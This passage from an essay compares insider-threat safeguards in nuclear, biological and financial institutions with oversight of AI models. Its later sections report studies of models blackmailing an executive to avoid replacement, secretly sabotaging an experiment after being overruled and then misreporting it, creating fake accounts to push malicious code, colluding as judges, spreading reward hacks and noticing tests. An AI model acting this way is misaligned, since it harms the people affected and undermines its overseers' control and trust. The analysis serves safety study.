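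People do seem to vary as Pettit supposes. For *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin and colleagues persuaded an American telephone fundraising company to vary how often it appeared to check employees' claims of success. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when checks seemed rarer, while many others did not respond. Those who cheated more tended to think worse of how the company treated them. Decent treatment may therefore reduce cheating, although people who want to cheat may also find reasons to dislike their employer.

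Holding harsher sanctions in reserve works only if the institution can survive the first offence. A tax office can send a polite letter, then impose a fine, then prosecute. No airline could have escalated its response to the Germanwings co-pilot, who deliberately crashed his plane, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone who intends to die.

Pettit's screens are more useful in such cases because they can remove an option without threatening anyone. A coded lock on a warhead stops the crew from firing without orders, which a loyal crew never wanted to do. So Pettit can accept some very strict safeguards, and his dispute with Hume is partly about what to do once those are in place.

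### Which replies the evidence supports

Defenders of strict rules reply that a rule that applies to everyone does not imply suspicion of anyone. This reply has the best experimental support. Falk and Kosfeld's agents accepted a minimum that no principal had chosen, and Schnedler and Vadovic found less resentment when control did not single out one person. The reply is strongest in large organisations where the rule exists before the employee arrives and applies to senior people too, as a coded lock would have applied to every British submarine commander. It is weaker when a manager decides whom to check, or introduces a rule just after falling out with someone.

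Another argument for controls is that they protect honest staff from suspicion. If £500 goes missing from a till that four cashiers share, all four are suspects, but if each had their own till, only one would be. This argument is plausible wherever the control records who did what, but researchers have tested it much less than the claim about uniform rules.

Whether a security control protects staff from coercion depends on its design. Pedersen describes how the insider at Brink's-Mat told the robbers which two guards held the keys and parts of the vault combination. Splitting the combination had therefore given the robbers two people to threaten instead of one. Time locks and codes held elsewhere protect staff better, if robbers know about them.

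Where a single defection would be intolerable, the case for strict rules depends less on how people feel about them. In Falk and Kosfeld's treatment with a minimum of 5, control halved the average gift but ensured that nobody gave less than 5. An employer that depends on everyone's extra effort would be worse off under such control, but a nuclear force would accept a large fall in average enthusiasm for a safeguard that really ruled out even one unauthorised launch.

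Even a nuclear force can't ignore loyalty, because some of its safeguards depend on it. A coded lock works even if the crew resents it, but commanders also rely on staff to report problems that a lock can't detect. A sergeant who feels like a suspect may decide not to report that a colleague has started drinking.

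## Matching safeguards to stakes and reversibility

Most institutions vary their suspicion of insiders according to how much harm someone in a given post could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. A laboratory that requires two people to be present around its plutonium will usually let one person order printer paper alone. Many institutions express these levels of suspicion as numbers.

### Limits on money and nuclear material

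Since October 2025, American federal officials with purchasing authority have generally been able to buy goods costing up to $15,000 without comparing quotes. Purchases between $15,000 and $350,000 mostly follow a simplified procedure, and larger ones need a more formal competition. The government accepts some small abuses in return for less paperwork. The rules forbid officials from avoiding scrutiny by splitting an order, such as dividing a $40,000 purchase into three.

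The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts nuclear material into three categories according to how useful it would be to someone building a bomb. Its 2011 recommendations set these limits for material that has not been in a reactor:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
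| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above its natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The IAEA recommends keeping Category III material in an area with controlled access, Category II material behind a guarded perimeter with alarms, and Category I material in an inner area within that perimeter. Whenever anyone is in the inner area, someone should be watching them, for example under a two-person rule.

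A tonne of ordinary reactor fuel is only Category III, while a plum-sized lump of plutonium can be Category I. This fits Pedersen's argument that the threat to an asset depends more on its value to the people who want it than on its price.

Category I starts well below the amounts the IAEA associates with a first bomb, which are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The margin helps because a thief can make several trips. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium a few dozen grams at a time from the Russian plant where he worked, and kept his thefts within the processing losses that the plant's accounts allowed for.

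### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded by requiring laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, and by making the FBI check the records of everyone with access to them. The checks covered things like serious convictions and illegal drug use.

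In August 2008 the FBI announced that the 2001 anthrax letters were the work of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland since 1980. Ivins had killed himself a week earlier, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in his care, but other people had access to it. The National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

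If the FBI was right, the attacker passed the record checks introduced after the attack and went on working with anthrax for years. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records and found a long history of mental illness, which they thought would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known about it. The panel started from the FBI's conclusion that he was guilty.

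In 2012 regulators created a stricter class, called Tier 1, for the agents that could do the most damage, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Employers must now judge whether people are suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep reassessing them afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems or a colleague's, and must decide who may enter outside normal hours. The rule on hours bears on the Ivins case, in which the FBI relied partly on his late nights alone in the laboratory. The rules do not require a second person to be present.

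Quantity matters less for live pathogens than for plutonium, because a thief who takes a few cells can grow more. The rules therefore require registration for any amount of live anthrax, while a scientist can keep up to a gram of the poison ricin without registering.

### How rare must a successful defection be?

A simple model shows why the grades differ so much. Let $N$ be the number of occasions each year on which an insider could defect, and $H$ the harm from one successful defection that nobody can recover or repair. Let $T$ be the average annual loss the institution will tolerate. If an insider defects successfully on any one occasion with probability $p$, the expected annual loss is $N \times p \times H$. Keeping this within $T$ requires

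$$p \le \frac{T}{N \times H}.$$

Suppose the water company makes 5,000 payments a year of £18,000 each, and its bank can usually recall enough of a stolen payment to leave a loss of £6,000. If the company will tolerate losing £30,000 a year, then

$$p \le \frac{30{,}000}{5{,}000 \times 6{,}000} = 0.001.$$

One payment in a thousand can go astray, or five a year.

Now suppose that staff at a laboratory handle a contagious virus 5,000 times a year, and that a deliberate release would do £10 billion of damage, none of it recoverable. Even if the laboratory's funders tolerate an average loss of £1 million a year,

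$$p \le \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{5{,}000 \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.00000002,$$

or one in 50 million. The laboratory needs a probability 50,000 times lower than the water company does, although its funders will tolerate a much larger average loss.

Good behaviour can provide enough evidence to meet the water company's limit but not the laboratory's. If each occasion is an independent trial, the number of occasions without a defection needed to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below a limit is about three divided by that limit. The water company would need 3,000 honest payments, which it makes in about seven months. The laboratory would need 150 million honest uses of the virus, which would take 30,000 years.

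The laboratory therefore has to rely mostly on safeguards that would work against an insider who defected. If an insider attempts a release on one occasion in a million, the safeguards must stop at least 49 of every 50 attempts. Although that is still demanding, the laboratory can test its locks and alarms with staged thefts, but it can't test whether its scientists will still be loyal in ten years.

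### When an audit is enough

The water company can rely on audits for much of its protection against theft. An accountant who finds a stolen payment after three weeks may recover some of the money, and learns which control to fix. The threat of punishment also deters theft reasonably well, since most thieves want to stay free to spend what they steal.

Detection and punishment help little after a release of anthrax. The FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins, and he died before he could be tried. An audit of the laboratory's flasks might have found the culprit sooner, but people would already have been exposed to the letters. Irreversible harm has to be prevented, for example with a lock that takes two people to open or screening that keeps the insider out of the post.

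Many harms become irreversible gradually. In February 2016 hackers sent $101 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. The bank recovered the $20 million that went to Sri Lanka, but most of the $81 million that reached the Philippines disappeared through casinos. The thieves were outsiders, but money sent by a dishonest clerk would also become harder to recover as it moved. A company that holds every payment to a new supplier for two days gives its accountant a chance to catch a fraudulent one before the money leaves.

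### Problems with the model

Using the model requires a value for $p$, and there is almost no data for the worst harms. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the United States has had one deadly attack by someone with authorised access to a dangerous pathogen. If it was wrong, there may have been none. Even one event is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 events over the same period, a range of more than 200-fold.

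People also disagree about $H$, and every tenfold change in $H$ changes the permitted $p$ tenfold. The anthrax letters killed five people, whereas a virus that spreads from person to person might kill millions or soon die out. Someone also has to put a monetary value on those deaths, and an estimate of £10 billion can depend on a great deal of guesswork that the figure doesn't show.

Insiders also choose when to act. The formula treats each use of the virus as an independent risk, but a scientist who has decided to steal it will wait for the easiest night. For a planned theft, it makes more sense to calculate the risk per scientist than per use. If the laboratory employs 50 scientists, the same tolerated loss allows each a one in 500,000 chance of a successful release per year.

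Average loss can also be the wrong quantity to limit. Losing £1 million every year and losing £10 billion once in 10,000 years have the same average, but the institution would survive only the first. Barings lost more than twice its recorded capital, so it had no later years over which to spread the loss. An institution that one defection could destroy should set $T$ much lower than its ordinary loss budget would suggest.

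If $H$ has no limit, the formula sets the permitted $p$ to zero, so nobody may have access, however good the safeguards are. This result is absurd, and according to the argument from trusted humans, premise 1 leads to the same absurdity.

### Making the possible harm smaller

Institutions rarely respond by trying to find perfectly loyal staff. Usually they reduce what one person could do.

The simplest safeguard is to cap the harm an insider can do. If a clerk can send at most £50,000 a day and an accountant reads the bank statement every five days, the clerk can take at most £250,000 before someone has a chance to notice. The company can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the clerk. Barings had no effective cap on the cash that London sent to Nick Leeson, and its checks were months apart.

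Another method is to divide the asset, as American nuclear forces do when they keep a warhead in one place and its code in another. This works less well for things that grow or accumulate. A thief can grow more anthrax from a small sample, so dividing a culture between two freezers only adds a second place to steal it from. Splitting 20 kg of highly enriched uranium among five buildings puts each store below the Category I limit but leaves five buildings to guard, and an insider with access to all of them can still collect the full amount.

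Removing the asset protects against every insider. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. Many research reactors have since switched to uranium that is much less useful in a bomb. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, leaving official stocks at only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia. Both governments keep the virus for research on vaccines and treatments, so the rest of the world still has to trust the staff at both sites.

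### Where institutions break their own rule

Two American agencies have treated the same kind of material differently. According to Lyman, the Department of Energy has for decades required two people to be present at its own facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial plants, had no comprehensive two-person rule, even for those handling Category I material. Its staff proposed one in 2011, estimating that it would cost $165,000 at the three Category I plants, one of them still under construction, and about $550,000 at eight less sensitive ones. The industry objected, the commissioners asked for a cost-benefit analysis, and in November 2013 the NRC deferred the proposal indefinitely.

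Lyman argues that no sensible calculation can put a value on preventing the theft of a bomb's worth of material, but a rough estimate is still useful. If a bomb made from stolen material would do $100 billion of damage, spending $165,000 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a theft by at least 1.65 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, but it would be odd if a second observer achieved less. A better objection is that the cost estimate looks low. Adding a second person to a single post around the clock costs several hundred thousand dollars a year, so the NRC's staff must have assumed that the plants needed a second person only for certain tasks or already had one nearby.

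The match between safeguards and stakes is weakest for people at the top. Members of Congress can receive classified information without the background investigation their aides must pass. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Company executives commit much larger frauds than their staff do, and often work under weaker checks.

There is a reason for some of this, since an intelligence agency that could deny secrets to legislators it found unsuitable could choose its own overseers. Voters and courts are supposed to supply the missing check, but they act slowly and mostly after the event, so they are better suited to reversible harms than to irreversible ones such as nuclear war. The same reason does not apply to company executives, because shareholders could require a second signature without raising a constitutional problem.

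Institutions also tend to add safeguards in response to disasters more than in response to estimates of harm. A stolen pathogen could have done about as much damage in 2000 as in 2012, but the extra checks on scientists came only after the 2001 anthrax letters and the FBI's accusation against Bruce Ivins.

### Guarding model weights from the people who build them

AI companies have begun to grade their safeguards in a similar way. They worry most about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights of a powerful model can run it without the developer's restrictions, and the developer can't recall a copy, so the theft is close to irreversible.

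The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The report sets out 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 should stop amateurs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a company that is a priority target of a state. The speaker adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. RAND's immediate advice, according to its newsletter, included giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes.

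Anthropic's safety policy originally promised that if a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of the model's weights. In May 2025 it activated the third level of these safeguards, ASL-3, for a new model. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights took up two terabytes and a thief could send out only 50 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying them all would take 40 days. This gives the company time to interrupt a theft that would otherwise take minutes.

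The ASL-3 standard covers only adversaries up to a certain level of capability, and Anthropic lowered that level shortly before activating the standard. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Two-party authorisation should still stop an ordinary employee who acts alone. But the people who know the systems best are the most able to get around the controls, and ASL-3 did not require protection against them. In the IAEA's terms, this is comparable to protecting plutonium with controls that need not stop the plant's own engineers.

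*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A substantially rewritten version of the policy replaced that scheme on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap, and provides for risk reports and external reviews of them. The policy now relies more on disclosure and judgement, and less on a threshold fixed in advance.

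California's SB 53 requires less than RAND's upper security levels. The law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company, but it does not set how strong the protection must be.

A two-person lock can't protect some of what an AI company knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques for improving models, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation or reveal by leaving a screen in view. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes another five levels of security. RAND notes that a company can gather its model weights in one place and guard them, whereas knowledge of these techniques is spread across code, messages and people's heads. To protect what employees carry in their heads, a company has to rely on vetting, contracts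 and goodwill, and on telling each person less.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Controls on ordinary staff do little about executives who wrongly decide that a model is safe enough. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, along with company laptops and desks. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. The company wants outsiders to see that material and publish their conclusions.

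Anthropic also treats the evaluators as possible sources of leaks. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), it withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic withholds the design details because METR also works with other companies, and because it considers them damaging if leaked but seldom needed to judge risk. Staff can share them with explicit approval. The six evaluators work under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR has no access to what they learn.

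The company grades evaluators' rights as well as their access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as Anthropic decides | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Same as tier 2 |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it may redact certain categories of information and decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

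In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company removed nothing.

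Anthropic intervened much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

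On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that the company's July models had already crossed one of its early warning thresholds. METR published this assessment even though Anthropic was its host.

SE Gyges had already rejected the comparison with bank examiners when Anthropic's chief executive floated the plan in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free access to AI companies' models, and admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator.

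The October terms partly resolve the first complaint, since evaluators who can publish without permission are harder to silence, and METR has used its reports to disagree with the company. They do not resolve the last complaint, because METR cannot demand documents, as a bank examiner can, and has no government behind it that can order the company to change course. But METR can publish its reports, while American bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

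Legal power also does not guarantee that supervisors will act on a danger they can see. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open criticisms from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not pressed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work because no government or pooled funding is available. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, though the team doing the work might feel less secure. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators'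 funding, access and independence.

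## What the human practice shows about standards for AI

Premise 3 of the argument from trusted humans is false as a general claim. The premise is that we rightly trust people with grave responsibilities even though nobody can rule out that they will betray us. The United States does not let any missile officer launch alone, however well the officer has behaved, and it designed its coded locks to hold even if an entire crew defects. The major exception is the president, who can order a launch alone, and most Americans in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with that.

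The argument needs premise 3, because a standard is absurd only if it condemns something we are right to do. Without that premise, the main objection to the disputed AI standard fails, though the standard could still be wrong.

Premise 3 does hold for some serious jobs. A family doctor sees patients alone and could kill one without anyone noticing. A public inquiry found that the English doctor Harold Shipman had killed 215 patients before police arrested him in 1998. Britain later tightened its checks on death certificates, but doctors still see patients alone. Putting a second doctor in every consulting room would leave many people untreated, and a murderous doctor can usually harm only one patient at a time.

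### Trust in groups

A defender of the argument can restate premise 3 to be about groups. Missile officers could launch without orders if the people who hold the codes joined them, and the three Russians working on a warhead could steal it together. No army or bank would survive if everyone who runs its safeguards defected. A standard that required institutions to survive this would forbid armies and banks, so the reductio seems to work after all.

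This reply succeeds against a standard that sets no limit on the number of defectors. However, it justifies trust in an arrangement with separate keys and people who have different loyalties and bosses. It gives no reason to let one AI model act alone, and it supports trusting a team of models only if they are unlikely to fail together.

Someone can also reject perfect standards without relying on premise 3. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay by someone who works on AI safety, calls perfect safety against all risks "doomed to fail" and warns that pursuing it will deprive people of their liberty. It also credits America's success to its checks and balances, and says its presidents have not all been saints. Checks and balances rest on an adversarial assumption, so the essay's position is closer to Hume's than to premise 3.

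*Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) uses "watchful trust" to mean trust combined with vigilant oversight. This describes how a bank treats its cashiers well. If trusting people means this, it is not absurd to conclude that an AI model needs oversight too.

### Drafting letters and treating water

Doctors and missile officers work under different safeguards mainly because they could do different amounts of harm. If the same principle applies to AI, the assurance a model needs depends on its job. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the models Anthropic uses internally.

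Suppose an insurer's model drafts 100,000 letters a year, which staff read before sending. Each bad letter that staff miss costs £200 to correct, and the insurer will accept losing £20,000 a year. Under the threshold model, the insurer can therefore accept one bad letter in a thousand. About 3,000 letters without a serious mistake would be good evidence that the system meets this limit. The insurer doesn't need to know whether the model is a Saint or a Sycophant, in Cotra's terms, as long as the letters are good.

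The readers must be able to recognise a bad letter, unlike the child in Cotra's story, who could not recognise a bad strategy. The text must also do no more than it appears to. A line of computer code is text, but it can move money if it goes straight into the program that pays claims. The insurer should therefore base its safeguards on what happens to the text next.

Suppose a water company lets a model adjust the chemicals at a treatment works 100,000 times a year, without anyone approving each change. A deliberate poisoning would do £500 million of irreversible harm, and the company will tolerate an average loss of £100,000 a year. The chance of a successful poisoning must then be no more than one in 500 million per adjustment. Showing this from good behaviour alone would take 1.5 billion adjustments, or 15,000 years.

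The company therefore needs safeguards that would work even if the model tried to poison the water. It could fit pumps that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose, and require an engineer to approve large changes with a key the model cannot access. It can test these safeguards by instructing a model to defeat them. However, waiting for an engineer will also slow the model's response to genuine contamination.

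Approval of an AI system should not be permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control, and that developers should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and recurrent authorisation. The American government made a similar change when it replaced periodic reinvestigations of its staff with continuous vetting.

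### Models as insiders

Researchers have tested how models behave when they have an insider's access and a motive to misuse it. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, placed 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses. Each model managed a firm's email and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

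Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its rate to 37%. No model blackmailed anyone when the scenario contained neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

Anthropic had searched for prompts that would produce this behaviour and had removed the honest alternatives, so the percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use. The company knew of no such case there at the time. But nobody had trained the models to blackmail people, and tests without a threat would have shown nothing wrong with them. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that ordinarily trained models can behave alike in every test and differ elsewhere, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes.

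Later models did better on these scenarios, but researchers found other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, including in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It also describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and its managers overruled it. In one run of the simulation, the model secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that the experiment had run successfully. It admitted this only when the project leader asked whether anything was missing from the report.

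Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. The researchers had adjusted the scenario against only some of these models, so a low rate does not show that the others are safe. The project leader's question required a specific answer about what had happened, much as the Defense Science Board hoped signatures would at Minot.

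A model has also acted against real people outside a simulation. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

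The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes models among possible insiders. It calls for developers of the most capable models to guard against insider threats, including sabotage by a model and a model's theft of its own weights.

### Can one copy check another?

Human safeguards work best when colleagues are unlikely to fail at the same time. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one may well mislead the other. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, observe that AI companies often use their own models to monitor their internal agents.

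Lynch and colleagues found that related models can share loyalties as well as blind spots. They asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they told the judges about how the developer would use the labels.

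| Judge | Wrong when told "non-compliant" labels would discourage refusals | Wrong when told "compliant" labels would do so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The correct answer was the same in both conditions, so the change must come from the stated consequence. The Claude judges acknowledged the refusal in some of their written reasoning, then mislabelled it to protect refusals in future models. When the correct label would discourage refusals, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%.

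More judges of the same kind would make this worse. If three calls to Mythos Preview decided each case by majority vote, and each was independently wrong 85.6% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 94% of the time. A majority of three calls to GPT-5.5 would be wrong about 3% of the time.

The comparison does not rank developers fairly, because every transcript showed a Claude model defending values that Claude models tend to hold. Another company's judges might protect different values. Mythos Preview's error rate also fell from 85.6% to 6.7% when clearer instructions specified that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliant, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

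Choosing a checker from another company probably reduces dependence, but nobody knows by how much. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated UK AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less prominently. Competing developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models may share weaknesses.

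Fake accounts like those in the July incident can also undermine any rule that counts approvals. Requiring two accounts to approve a change adds no protection if one agent controls both.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six advanced models. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents from writing code to trick the tests and told them to report a task that could not be done. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

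In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then planted accepted cheats in the file. The last column below shows the results of THERP's dependence formula, with each decision to cheat counted as a failed check.

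| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view | Implied dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 0.93 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 0.85 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 0.49 |

On the THERP scale, these values range from high to almost complete dependence. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, so the results are much stronger evidence about that model than about AI agents in general.

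Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The planted cheater's code showed other agents how to pass a test that honest code could not, so some may have copied it as a useful technique without taking it as permission to cheat.

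Warnings from honest agents helped, much as tips from employees do. When the file did not mark the cheat as accepted, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the file had marked it as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

The study shows that several agents can break the same rule without conspiring, which defeats a *k*-of-*n* rule just as a conspiracy would. The agents did not agree on a plan, hide one another's cheating or divide the work of a fraud. The closest thing to recruitment was a chat message in which the cheater recommended the method, and about as many agents cheated with the message (53 of 84) as without it (54 of 84). The study does not show whether models would conspire.

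The Claude judges that protected another Claude model's refusals came closer to collusion, although they exchanged no messages with it. Models that share a goal may be able to help each other without recruiting a partner, so an informant would have no conversation to report.

### What is known about how often models defect

Banks know roughly how much they lose to fraud and use that figure to decide how much to spend on controls. The most serious betrayals by insiders, such as Aldrich Ames's spying for the Soviet Union from 1985, are too rare for anyone to estimate a rate. AI developers have an advantage because they can save everything a model does. They can also put the same model in the same tempting situation thousands of times, which is impossible with a person.

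Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for more incidents like the four in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or about one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. In UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five.

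The two rates measure different behaviour in different settings, and an average over millions of mostly routine tasks is weak evidence about an agent with internet access and a hard target. The search also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. An earlier search had missed some transcripts that included the fourth incident, and Anthropic noticed this only while gathering material to share with METR.

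Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The 2025 blackmail study asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but a gap that large is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests.

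Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a UK AISI test before its release, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

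The 96% figure alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of the test. If the model were equally suspicious in real use, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use. By Santos-Grueiro's bound, that suspicion could not then make it behave differently in the two situations. Testers would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use.

Evidence from inside the model is more worrying. Anthropic's own analysis of internal signals, discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it look better or worse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's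 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 on the hacking exercise because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

A reliable lie detector for models would help, but researchers would need known examples of lying to check that it worked. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack good examples. A model that lies in a made-up scenario may be playing a role, following a learned reflex or trying to deceive someone, and these can look the same from outside. Polygraph researchers had a similar difficulty, because most of the liars they tested had committed only mock crimes.

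### Punishment and long records

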